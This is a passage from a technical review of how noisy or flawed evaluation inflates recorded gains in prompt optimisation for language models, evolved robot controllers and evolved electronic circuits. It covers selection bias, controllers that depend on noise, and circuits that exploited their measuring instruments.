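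A run that starts from a good instruction is closer to the assumptions of the worked example. The newer Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction produced by one of its own earlier runs, and on TREC only 5% of its rewrites were improvements. Over eight runs with 16 questions, the average recorded gain was 14.8 points, while true accuracy changed by −1.5 points, give or take 2.7. With 256 questions, the recorded gain was 6.0 points and the true gain was 4.6. Hu and Tang added four of the eight runs after seeing the first four, so they treat the combined result as exploratory.

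The data show some signs of lock-in. In the first generation, before the incumbent had won a comparison, the rewrites that greedy acceptance chose using 16 questions overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 predicted by the model for fresh questions. Rewrites that had to beat an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the same model. In the exploratory runs that scored every candidate, the share of candidates that appeared better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. The share that did better on the held-out questions fell less, from 50% to 16%. But most of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the 600-question measurement, so greedy acceptance may not have missed much. The experiments do not establish that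 lock-in caused either pattern.

### Stricter acceptance rules

If greedy acceptance takes too many harmful changes, demanding stronger evidence should help. The pre-registered study tried three ways of doing so:

- A significance test accepted a rewrite only if it won clearly more of the questions on which the two versions differed.
- A calibrated rule estimated the true effect by shrinkage, with values of μ and s from pilot runs.
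- Select-then-confirm picked the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.

None of the alternative acceptance rules beat greedy acceptance over complete runs. With 16 questions, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance on average, with a standard error of 1.1, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, with a standard error of 1.2. The significance test ended 7.4 points lower on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 points lower with the larger one. It was too strict for so little data. With the smaller model, it accepted only two rewrites in eight runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 22.

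However, the calibrated rule had beaten greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision when the decisions were replayed with fresh questions. Perhaps lock-in already makes greedy acceptance cautious when the questions stay the same, so an additional threshold mainly blocks useful changes.

Shawn had more success with a sequential test, which evaluates an edit one problem at a time and accepts it once the evidence is strong enough. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The test accepted only this edit in every run, whereas 30 to 42% of the edits accepted by the greedy rule brought no gain. An effect that large is easy to detect with 40 problems. In the pilot runs on TREC, however, the first rewrites gained only about 5 or 6 points on average. Sixteen questions cannot reliably distinguish a gain that small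 from zero, so a cautious rule rejects such rewrites.

### Larger test sets or more candidates

A search with a fixed budget must trade the number of candidates it tries against how accurately it measures each one. Hu and Tang examined this tradeoff in GEPA, an existing program that evolves a pool of instructions and returns the one with the best validation score. After 1,000 evaluations on single questions, GEPA with 16 validation questions recorded a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was 1.2. With 256 validation questions, the recorded gains were within 3 points of the real ones, but the real gains were no larger than with 16. The smaller set let GEPA try far more candidates. After 2,250 evaluations, its pool held 91 instructions with 16 questions and 9 with 256.

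MIPROv2, an optimiser that chooses from a fixed list of proposed instructions, gave a different result on TREC, where the larger set raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points. It tested nearly the same list with both sets, so the smaller set did not add candidates to make up for the noise.

Correcting the recorded gain takes fewer evaluations than preventing the error. In the self-improvement runs with 16 questions, scoring only the first and latest instructions on 64 questions the search had not used removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search.

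### From instructions to robot controllers

These experiments evolved instructions for language models, not robot controllers. The arithmetic of greedy acceptance applies to both, because it depends only on the true effects of the changes and the errors of the comparison. The experiments' numerical results don't apply to controllers, because a random mutation of a network's weights may do harm more or less often than a rewrite by a language model that has just seen four of its mistakes, and a robot's score may be more or less noisy than a count of correct answers.

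Lock-in also works somewhat differently in robots. Hu and Tang's models gave nearly the same answers each time, so luck came mostly from the choice of questions. A physical robot encounters new sensor errors in every trial, so re-evaluating the incumbent replaces a lucky score with a fresh one, and lock-in occurs only if the search stores scores. It does not occur in a search that replaces its whole population every generation, because no controller carries an old score into the next one.

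In simulation, an experimenter can accidentally create the same problem as the reused question set. Giving every controller in a generation the same starting positions and random errors makes the comparison between them fairer. But if these conditions also stay the same from one generation to the next, the search can accumulate changes that just happen to suit them, as happened with the language models and their 16 questions.

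### A search over code-writing pipelines

McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, evolved pipelines rather than instructions. In each pipeline, one small language model wrote a Python program, the computer ran it against tests, and a model tried to repair it if it failed. The search selected the models, the number of repair stages and how often those stages were repeated. It kept a population of 20 pipelines, copied the best two unchanged into the next generation and scored every pipeline once on 25 problems. The sample of problems changed between generations, so a pipeline could not keep a high rank for long because of one lucky sample.

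McAndrews ran four configurations five times each on the full set of 164 problems, and each configuration's average was 5 to 7% below its result in an earlier single run. The best evolved pipeline, for example, solved 106 problems in the single run but averaged 98.2 over the five. McAndrews takes this as evidence that the search selects lucky pipelines, but the evidence is weak because the other three configurations were hand-built. An unselected single run is as likely to fall below the average as above it, yet all four were above it, by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the spread between repeated runs. Either the single runs had themselves been chosen for their good results, or something else differed between the two sets of tests.

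During the search, the two best champions solved 22 and 21 of their 25 problems (88% and 84%), but they averaged only 57% and 60% on the full set. Easier samples may account for part of the difference, but luck alone could produce much of it. A pipeline that solves 60% of problems would solve 15 out of 25 on average, but the best of 20 such pipelines would solve about 19 if every result were independent.

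The champion that solved 21 problems during the search did better on the full set, averaging 98.2 solved problems against the other's 93.8. McAndrews concludes that search scores do not reliably indicate quality across runs. The reversal proves little, because the two champions differed by only one problem during the search and had faced different samples. But a lead of one problem in 25 is far too small to show which of two pipelines is better.

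## Controllers that need sensor noise, or its absence, to work

A noise-dependent controller works only at a particular level or kind of sensor noise, and that level can be zero. Running more trials at the same noise level therefore does not expose the dependence.

### Thirty runs at three noise levels

In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues tested how the noise in a simulator affects the controllers that evolve in it. They wrote equations for the Khepera's infrared sensors, light sensors and wheels, and fitted the constants to measurements from a real robot. They also measured how much the real readings and movements fluctuated. They then evolved controllers with no noise, with random errors of the observed size, or with errors of twice the observed standard deviation.

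There were two tasks. In obstacle avoidance, the robot drove around a 50 cm square arena that contained four cardboard cylinders. Its score was

V × (1 − √D)

where V is the normalised sum of the wheel speeds over the trial and D is the absolute value of the summed difference between the two wheels. Left and right turns cancel out in D, so the formula rewards driving fast without favouring one side. In light seeking, the robot started at one end of a 110 by 70 cm arena, facing a random direction, and had to reach a desk lamp at the other end. Its score was 1 divided by the sum of its squared distances from the lamp at every time step.

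Each combination of task and noise level had five runs, which makes thirty in all. A run started with 64 random networks and made 1,000 evaluations, each the average of two trials of 20 simulated seconds. Jakobi and colleagues then loaded the evolved controllers onto the real robot and gave each one two marks out of ten. One mark was for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, judged over repeated tests, and the other for how closely its real behaviour corresponded to its simulated behaviour. The averages were:

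| Task | Simulator noise | Behaviour in simulation | Correspondence with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Zero | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Observed | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | Zero | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | Observed | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Behaviour in simulation and on the real robot matched best at the observed noise level in both tasks. The mismatches at the other two levels were mostly in the expected direction. Seven of the ten controllers evolved without noise moved more noisily on the real robot, and nine of the ten evolved with doubled noise were less noisy or less responsive there. But six of the ten evolved at the observed level were also a little noisier on the real robot, so the simulator probably still left out some of the real noise.

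Behaviour in simulation was also best at the observed noise level, though only slightly so in light seeking. Jakobi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trials. Without noise, "hit or miss" strategies evolved that did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others, and two trials were too few to reveal this. With double the observed noise, the same controller could get very different scores in two otherwise identical evaluations. They consider it a coincidence that the same noise level was best on both measures.

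### How much the marks can prove

Five controllers per group is a small sample, and the marks within a group vary widely. In each task, observed noise leads either alternative in correspondence by only about 1.6 to 2.1 times the standard error of the difference. Pooling the two tasks gives a lead of 2.0 marks over zero noise and 1.8 over double noise, both with a standard error of about 0.7. This is fairly good evidence that the observed level transferred best, although both comparisons use the same ten controllers evolved with observed noise. The experiment cannot show whether too little noise is worse than too much. Double noise is slightly worse than zero noise in light seeking only because one controller got a mark of 2, without which the double-noise average would be 6.3 instead of 5.4.

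The marks are also subjective. Jakobi and colleagues could not think of a suitable objective scoring system, so they marked their own controllers, and they do not say whether they knew each one's noise level when they marked it. The correspondence mark also does not measure how well a controller performs. One light-seeker got 10 for correspondence but only 5 for behaviour, because it behaved in the same mediocre way in simulation and in reality.

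The experiment added noise to the motors as well as the sensors, so its averages do not isolate the effect of sensor noise. As Jakobi and colleagues point out, the Khepera, with its very accurate motors, is also probably far easier to simulate than most robots. *Revisiting the Use of Noise in Evolutionary Robotics* (du Plessis, Phillips and Pretorius, 2022) reports a maze-navigation experiment in which simulator noise again improved transfer to a real robot. The benefit was limited under some conditions, and the best noise level appeared to depend on what was causing the reality gap.

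The strongest evidence for noise-dependent controllers comes from two cases, because in each Jakobi and colleagues could explain how the behaviour worked and why it failed.

### Exact right angles in a noiseless simulator

One of the obstacle avoiders from the noiseless simulator always turned exactly ninety degrees. This took it around the room in a closed circuit, which it could repeat forever while scoring well. Without noise, the same situation always produces the same movement, so once the robot returns to an earlier state, it must follow the same path again.

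The controller was also blind on one side, which did no harm as long as the robot kept to its circuit. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it could not settle into the circuit and ended up hitting objects. The controller scored 4 for behaviour and 5 for correspondence.

Small errors are enough to ruin such a route. If each real turn has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and the robot doesn't realign itself with the walls, then after 16 turns its heading error has a standard deviation of 3 × √16, or 12 degrees. Over the next 30 cm, an error of that size takes the robot about 6 cm off course, roughly its own width.

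A related shortcut evolved in a simulated version of the homing task that Floreano and Mondada had used on a physical robot. In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Seth compared six controllers evolved with a lot of simulator noise to six evolved with very little. The robot's battery ran down unless it drove over a charging area in one corner, next to a light. Both groups scored equally high, but the low-noise controllers just drove straight ahead and turned when they reached a wall. Because their arena was predictable, this routine regularly took them through the charging corner.

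The difference became visible when Seth removed the light or the charging area from the arena. The low-noise controllers carried on much as before, while the high-noise ones searched near where the charger had been or circled when the light was gone. Only the high-noise controllers transferred to a real Khepera. Each evaluation had consisted of twelve trials, six times as many as in the experiment by Jakobi and colleagues, but twelve trials in nearly identical, predictable conditions could not reveal the problem. Seth's high-noise condition also varied the size of the arena and of the charging area between trials, so sensor noise alone may not account for the difference.

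### A light-seeker that needed double the real noise

The second case is the light-seeker with a correspondence mark of 2. In the simulator with double noise, it behaved nearly optimally, if noisily, and earned a 7. On the real robot, it jittered rapidly from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

The network used two light sensors, one on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. If the lamp was to the left, the left sensor drove the right wheel and the robot turned left, towards the lamp. To drive straight ahead, the robot needed both sensors active at once. But when it faced the lamp directly, each sensor was only just illuminated. The network received the readings in coarse bands, and both fell into the lowest band, which produced no forward drive. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both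 readings into a higher band at the same time, and the robot moved forward.

The effect of the noise level can be calculated for a simplified version. Suppose both sensors receive a signal of 0.8 when the robot faces the lamp, and a reading has to exceed 1 to drive a wheel. Each reading has an independent, normally distributed error at every time step. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the error has to exceed two standard deviations, which happens in 2.3% of steps. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it only has to exceed one, which happens in 15.9% of steps. Since the robot moves forward only if both readings exceed 1 together, these probabilities have to be squared:

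| Standard deviation of the noise | One given sensor above 1 | Both sensors above 1 | Expected number of times in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 2.5% | 5 |

The simulator updated the network every 100 milliseconds, so 200 steps correspond to one 20-second trial. Doubling the noise from the lower level to the higher one makes the robot's pushes forward almost fifty times as frequent, from one every three minutes or more to one every four seconds on average.

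This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent, but Meeden found that the errors of neighbouring light sensors can be strongly correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, two equally lit sensors would always exceed the threshold together. At the lower noise level, this would happen between four and five times in 200 steps, almost as often as with independent errors at the higher level. A controller of this type therefore depends on the correlation between sensor errors as well as the amount of noise.

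The simulated robot really did reach the lamp, so only a test at a different noise level would have exposed the problem.

### Noise as a resource

A controller can need sensor noise without being faulty. If the same noise is present when the robot is in use, this need adds nothing to spurious fitness, because the evaluation measures performance under the right conditions.

The textbook example of useful noise is stochastic resonance, in which moderate noise lets a system detect a signal too weak to cross its threshold alone. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (Eckstein and Srinivasan, 2026) explains the best noise level as a compromise between too little noise to push the system across the threshold and so much that the crossings become unpredictable.

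Take a detector that responds whenever its input exceeds 1. The input is 0.8 if the lamp is ahead and 0.2 if it is not, plus a normally distributed error. Without noise, the detector never responds. With noise, it responds in the following shares of time steps:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Lamp ahead | Lamp not ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0% | 16 points |
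| 0.5 | 34% | 5% | 29 points |
| 1.0 | 42% | 21% | 21 points |
| 2.0 | 46% | 34% | 12 points |

The detector best distinguishes the lamp's presence from its absence when the noise has a standard deviation just under 0.5. With much more noise, it responds almost as often without the lamp as with it.

Lowering the threshold would work far better than adding noise. With a threshold of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the detector would respond 99.9% of the time when the lamp is ahead and 0.1% of the time when it is not. Eckstein and Srinivasan make the general point that stochastic resonance occurs only in systems that could be improved by changing something other than the noise. But if the hardware fixes the threshold, using the noise may be the best solution a search can find.

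If a controller needs more sensor noise than the real robot has, a programmer can easily add random numbers to the readings. The variances of independent errors add, so doubling a standard deviation of σ takes extra noise with a standard deviation of √3 × σ, or about 1.7σ. In principle, this could have made the jittering light-seeker work, if its only problem was the amount of noise. A controller that needs perfect readings has no equally simple fix, because averaging several readings reduces the noise but also slows the robot's reactions.

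### Networks tested with their noise removed

The most direct way to test whether a network needs noise is to change the noise after evolution. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1992), in *Incremental Evolution of Neural Network Architectures for Adaptive Behaviour*, did this with two networks that steered a simulated robot to the centre of a circular arena. The noise was inside the network, not in the sensors. During evolution, every neuron received a random number between −0.1 and +0.1 at each update. The two networks averaged around 65, where an ideal controller would have scored about 85 and a robot that never moved less than 1.

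They retested both networks over 80 trials at each of several noise levels, from zero to ±1.0. Both did best near ±0.1, the level at which they had evolved. As noise rose above that level, one network deteriorated gradually and the other failed quickly. With no noise, both networks' average scores fell significantly, although their best scores remained high. The averages fell because there were more trials in which the network's activity died down and the robot stopped moving, which gave scores close to zero. When noise was present, small random inputs could build up in the networks' feedback loops and keep the networks from getting stuck in an inactive state.

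In a companion report, *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, however, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) switched off the internal noise in one of the same networks to trace how it worked, and reported that the robot's performance did not degrade significantly. Both statements could be true if the noiseless robot usually reached the centre but occasionally failed to set off, since a few typical runs would then look normal. Even so, the evidence that some controllers really need noise comes from only two networks, and the reports differ on how much the noise mattered for one of them.

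Internal noise in these networks is harmless if it is still present when the robot is used. The robot's on-board computer could provide it by simulating the network together with its random inputs. If someone instead built the network out of electronic circuits, Cliff and colleagues point out, the simulated noise would have to match the circuits' noise fairly closely.

### Noise that becomes part of the calculation

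A network can come to depend on noise even when it doesn't need noise to push it across a threshold. Eckstein and Srinivasan used a gradient method instead of evolution to train recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another. The tasks included calculating a sine curve and steering a particle through a maze. When noise entered each neuron along with its other inputs, the networks usually performed best at the noise level used in training and worse without noise.

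The cause is a shift in the neurons' average output. Many of these neurons pass on their total input if it is positive and output zero if it is negative. Suppose the total input averages zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The neuron passes on only the positive fluctuations, so its average output is 0.1/√(2π), or about 0.04. Training adjusts the rest of the network to this extra 0.04. Removing the noise then reduces the neuron's output to zero and makes the final result systematically wrong. In the maze, the particle stopped short of its destination. A neuron with an average input of 0.5 would hardly be affected, since noise of this size almost never makes its input negative.

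Eckstein and Srinivasan checked this explanation by calculating how far the noise moved the network's stable states. The shifts approximately predicted the errors at zero noise. When they added the noise after the cut-off instead of before it, the networks performed best without noise. All of their tasks required the output to settle at a fixed value, and they note that other tasks, such as walking, may work differently. They did not add noise to the sensors, but sensor errors reach a neuron through the same total input, so they could cause the same shift.

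They describe the effect as overfitting, because training adapts the network to a particular noise level, and they distinguish it from stochastic resonance. The jittering light-seeker resembles both. It needed noise to cross a threshold and move forward, as in stochastic resonance, but the search could also alter the network's thresholds and connections. Because every trial used doubled noise, there was little selection pressure for settings that worked without it.

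### Noise during evolution does not always create a need for it

Other evolved networks kept working when the noise was gone. *Neural Uncertainty and Sensorimotor Robustness* (Fernandez-Leon and Di Paolo, 2007) found that controllers evolved with moderate neural noise remained robust to disruptions even when tested without it. *Neural Noise Induces the Evolution of Robust Behaviour by Avoiding Non-functional Bifurcations* (Fernandez-Leon and Di Paolo, 2008) found that simulated light-seeking robots whose controllers evolved with neural noise were more robust and could still function without it.

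They suggest that noise steers the search towards networks whose dynamics are hard to disturb. A small change in a network's inputs or parameters can cause a bifurcation, a qualitative change in its behaviour, such as the loss of a stable state the robot relied on. Under noise, a network close to a harmful bifurcation will tend to fail in some trials, so selection favours networks that are further away or that still work after the change. On this account, the surviving network has a safety margin that remains when the noise is removed, so noise improves the search but the finished behaviour does not depend on it.

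Ragusa, Schossau and Hintze (2019), in *Controller Noise and the Evolution of Exploration and Exploitation*, added noise to the sensors, internal states and outputs of agents that had to explore and navigate. Low to moderate noise greatly improved the evolved agents, but the benefit shrank as the task placed more weight on exploration. Noise might help a finished agent directly, for instance by getting it out of a repetitive path, or it might have helped the evolutionary search find a better agent. These two explanations can be hard to tell apart from scores alone, but they can be tested by switching off the noise. An agent that then loses its advantage was relying on noise for its behaviour, whereas one that keeps it benefited from noise during evolution.

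## Scores computed from sensors, and circuits that exploited the instrument

The jittering light-seeker did reach its lamp in the simulator. In other cases, noise or a stray signal in the measuring channel gives a controller a high score for something it never did. More trials do not remove this error, just as they do not remove the small bias in the light-seeker's balance factor.

### Distance summed from noisy positions

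Suppose an overhead camera tracks a robot, and the score is the distance travelled, calculated by adding up the straight-line distances between successive position fixes. The camera's errors are independent from one fix to the next, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm along each axis. The robot stands still while the camera takes 200 fixes.

The difference between two successive fixes has a standard deviation of √2 cm along each axis. Its length, √(Δx² + Δy²), cannot be negative, and for normal errors it averages √2 × √(π/2) = √π, or about 1.77 cm. The 199 gaps between fixes therefore add up to about 3.5 metres. This total has a standard deviation of about 16 cm across trials. Averaging 100 trials reduces that to 1.6 cm, but the average is still 3.5 metres too high.

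Ranacher, Brunauer and colleagues (2015), in *Why GPS makes distances bigger than they are*, prove this result for any distribution of errors, normal or not, whose mean is the same at both points. Errors along the line from the true start to the true end cancel on average, so the measured displacement along that line averages the true distance. But the measured length also includes sideways displacement, which can only make it longer. The average measured distance is therefore greater than the true one, except in special cases such as identical errors at both ends.

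Sideways errors matter less when the robot moves further between fixes:

| True movement between fixes | True distance | Average measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 m | 3.5 m |
| 1 cm | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 2 cm | 4.0 m | 5.1 m |
| 5 cm | 10.0 m | 10.4 m |
| 10 cm | 19.9 m | 20.1 m |

The noise hides most of the difference between standing still and crawling, but on average the faster robot still scores higher. The ranking can reverse if the camera is less accurate in one part of the arena. With an error of 3 cm per axis in a badly lit corner, a robot parked there would score 10.6 metres and beat one that drove 10 metres elsewhere. Selection would then favour controllers that find the corner and stop.

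A faster camera makes the problem worse. With 400 fixes in the same trial, the motionless robot scores about 7 metres. Noonan, Fleming and colleagues (2019) show in *Scale-insensitive estimation of speed and distance traveled from animal tracking data* that if errors are uncorrelated in time, the measured speed grows without limit as the sampling rate rises. Sampling too rarely makes the measured distance too short, because straight lines between fixes cut off the curves in the path. Correlated errors add less false distance, as Ranacher and colleagues explain, because similar errors mostly cancel when one fix is subtracted from the next. If successive errors had a correlation of 0.9, the motionless robot would score about 1.1 metres instead of 3.5.

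Net displacement, the distance between the first and last fix, would give the motionless robot only about 2 cm, but it would also give almost nothing to a robot that drove several laps and ended where it began. Averaging works if it is done before the length is calculated. Averaging each block of 20 fixes and then adding up the distances between these averages cuts the false distance to about 4 cm, though it also blurs tight turns. Noonan and colleagues instead leave the tracking device in a fixed place to measure its error, then fit a model of the animal's movement that accounts for it. Even without such a model, one trial with the robot switched off would reveal the false 3.5 metres before the search began.

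### Scores from the robot's own sensors

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved controllers for a real Khepera that drove around a corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. Their score was

V × (1 − √D) × (1 − I)

V is again wheel speed, D is the difference in speed between the two wheels, and I is the highest reading among the robot's infrared proximity sensors. All three are scaled from 0 to 1. The robot measured them itself, and each generation took about 39 minutes.

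V measures how fast the wheels turn rather than how far the robot travels, and I measures reflected infrared light rather than distance. A controller can therefore score higher without avoiding obstacles any better. Suppose the first two factors multiply to 0.6 and the nearest wall gives a reading of 0.5, so the score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.30. If one sensor is weak and reads only 0.1 at the same distance, a controller that keeps this sensor turned to the wall scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54 while driving just as fast and just as close to the wall.

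Random errors also affect I, because the highest of several noisy readings tends to be too high. In the middle of a corridor, where the sensors on both sides have equal true readings, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 would raise the larger reading by about 0.03 on average. A weak sensor has a much larger effect.

The weak sensor is an invented example, and the experiment's results suggest that nothing like it happened there. The Khepera has six proximity sensors on one side and two on the other, but its body is round and the formula treats both directions of travel alike. In every run, the robots evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front, though they might have driven the other way if having fewer sensors near the wall had raised their scores. Controllers that did drive the other way tended to get stuck in corners or fail to detect collisions at the side, and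 soon disappeared from the population. The best controllers also avoided obstacles in new surroundings and on other Kheperas, whose sensors responded slightly differently. An advantage based on one robot's weak sensor would probably not have carried over to another robot.

Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, argue against relying on an outside instrument for the score, although they acknowledge that proximity sensors cannot reliably measure distance. Outside instruments are expensive, and results that depend on them may not carry over to places without them. Such scores can also build in an observer's mistaken idea of how to do the task. In one of their experiments, predator robots evolved to catch a faster prey, with a score based on how quickly they touched it. When Floreano and Urzelai measured the same predators by their distance from the prey, all of them did badly.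 Some were good at catching prey by waiting beside a wall until it came past, and the distance measure would have penalised them for not chasing it. A low reading on a second instrument therefore does not prove that the original score was spurious.

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, computed the score using a light sensor on the robot whose readings the controller did not receive. The sensor was mounted under the robot, a Khepera, and detected the colour of the floor. The robot had to switch on a lamp by driving over a black patch, and then earned points for staying on a grey patch near the lamp.

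This separation doesn't prevent exploitation, because selection favours any behaviour that raises the reading, whether or not the controller can access that reading. If the sensor registered a shadow on the floor as grey, controllers that happened to stop there would leave more offspring.

### A tone detector and its faulty integrator

The same problem arises when a search evolves electronic circuits. Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit of 100 logic cells on a reconfigurable chip. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a different output voltage for each. Each evaluation presented five half-second bursts of each tone, and an analogue integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

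|k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)| / 10

With k₁ and k₂ both set to 1, the search got stuck on circuits that just passed their input to their output. These should have scored zero, because a square wave has the same average voltage at either frequency. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so they scored above zero. Thompson fixed this by choosing k₁ and k₂ so that such a circuit scored exactly zero.

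The absolute value lets a circuit succeed with either tone as the high output, but it also gives points for an error in either direction. The best circuit in the first random population produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero, which Thompson attributes to noise. The calibration may have contributed, since k₁ and k₂ differ by 0.7%, so a constant 5 volts would get a small positive score even without noise. The search still eventually found a circuit that distinguished the tones perfectly.

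### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment in which an evolutionary search had to build an oscillator out of ten transistors. An oscillator produces a regularly repeating signal, in this case at 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to put on a chip, so Layzell wanted to evolve a precise oscillator without any. The transistors plugged into a board of programmable switches, and a computer connected them differently for each candidate circuit.

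Random connections between transistors are very unlikely to oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, the search had nothing to start from. He therefore rewarded the amplitude of any output, "even if the signal was just noise". The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and a otherwise

Here a is the average amplitude and f is the average frequency over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, or 2 milliseconds in all. The terms f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies, so their ratio rewards a steady signal. The last factor is greatest at the target of 25 kHz and falls off evenly on both sides. The 60 Hz limit prevented the circuits from scoring with the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply.

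A converter measured the frequency by producing a voltage proportional to it. The constant of proportionality, k, was set so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts. A perfectly steady 25 kHz signal therefore earned 3 points for its frequency, while a signal that varied between 20 and 30 kHz but averaged 25 kHz earned 2.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved directly in hardware to reach their target frequency.

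Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. Their signals had an amplitude of only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell conclude that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which happened to be stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. They do not say how many circuits did this.

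The reward for amplitude favored amplifiers, but it can explain little of the high scores. If amplitude was counted in volts, a 50-millivolt signal earned only 0.05 points for it. Most of the score must then have come from the frequency term. The instrument could not distinguish a signal the circuit generated from one it picked up, so either could score on frequency.

A radio receiver needs an aerial and a high input impedance, which lets it respond to a signal while drawing almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby and fell again if the person was earthed. This supports the high-impedance explanation. Bird and Layzell do not describe a test with the computers switched off,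 which would have been the most direct evidence that the signals came from the computers.

The high score was mainly measurement error, and it would often have recurred as long as the computers were on.

### The oscilloscope as a component

In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was observing them with. An oscilloscope lets a very small current through it to 0 volts, and the circuits had come to depend on that path. In a simulation, the circuit worked with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, which confirmed this explanation.

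Unlike the radio, these circuits worked as intended while the oscilloscope was connected. In the equation for spurious fitness, the problem was dependence on conditions, not measurement error. The simulation suggests that leaving a 10-million-ohm resistor in the oscilloscope's place would fix it.

Other dependencies were harder to explain. Some oscillators ran until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering. If the computer then set up the circuit again, the circuit worked with the iron on or off. But it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, perhaps because it relied on an electric charge left by the original sequence. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%, compared with the 1% tolerance for success.

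### A faulty result or a new sensor

Bird and Layzell treat the radio more as an example of how new senses arise in nature than as a failure. Evolution reuses whatever is available. The small bones of the mammalian ear, for instance, descend from bones that once supported gills and later jaws. Nobody had given the circuits a radio sensor or listed radio waves among their possible inputs, yet the search produced a receiver from transistors, switches and metal tracks.

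They know of only one earlier device that formed its own sensor this way. In 1958, the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of iron salt solution in which metal threads grew between electrodes. A trainer rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more threads to grow. Pask trained such a device to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one in about half a day.

According to Bird and Layzell, a device can develop a new sensor only if it exists in the physical world, its parts have no fixed functions, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus. They consider this practically impossible in simulation, because a programmer must decide in advance which stimuli exist and how they affect each part.

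Their argument explains why the search could find a radio, but a new sensor is not necessarily useful. Pask rewarded his device for telling sounds apart, so its sensitivity to sound served the task. The radio's sensitivity to the nearby computers helped it imitate an oscillator, but the circuit would have been useless to an engineer who needed a 25 kHz signal. Restricting the circuits to conventional designs would make them easier to understand, but as Bird and Layzell point out, it would also rule out unconventional solutions that work.

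### Changing the measurement

A second instrument can reveal an error only if it doesn't share that error. The oscilloscope revealed the radio because it displayed the signal itself and did so for longer than 2 milliseconds. A second converter with the same sampling window would have made the same error. If the second instrument also contributes to the score, the search can exploit its errors too, which is a reason to keep some checks out of selection.

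Longer sampling would have made the radio less successful. Suppose a stray signal looks steady in half of all 2-millisecond windows, and the score is the lowest result from ten windows spread over a second. If the windows are independent, the signal looks steady in all ten only about once in a thousand evaluations. But setting up and measuring a circuit originally took about 8 milliseconds, so each evaluation would take more than a hundred times as long. Longer sampling would not help if a computer emitted a perfectly steady signal. Preventing the circuit from exploiting that signal would require changing the test conditions, such as by putting the board in a metal enclosure or having computers on in some trials and off in others.

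Thompson shuffled the ten tones into a new order for each evaluation, so a circuit could not succeed by learning the sequence. But the best circuit's score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and its output was no longer perfect when the chip was much hotter or colder than during evolution. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would not take longer. He was not certain this would work, because no set of tests can cover every combination of conditions.

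The remaining option is to stop rewarding noise. Layzell required a successful oscillator to reach an amplitude of 100 millivolts. If the frequency term had counted only for signals above that amplitude, the radio signals of 10 to 50 millivolts would have scored almost nothing. A search might then have evolved a stronger amplifier, but that would have been harder.

A strict threshold can also leave the search with nothing to select. Layzell's search needed the reward for amplitude to get started, and Thompson's earlier experiments failed when the score depended only on whether the output was above or below a fixed voltage. An experimenter could reward any amplitude at first and introduce the 100-millivolt threshold once some circuits begin to oscillate, but by then the population might already consist mostly of circuits that act as radios.

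## How noise inflates value and reward in reinforcement learning

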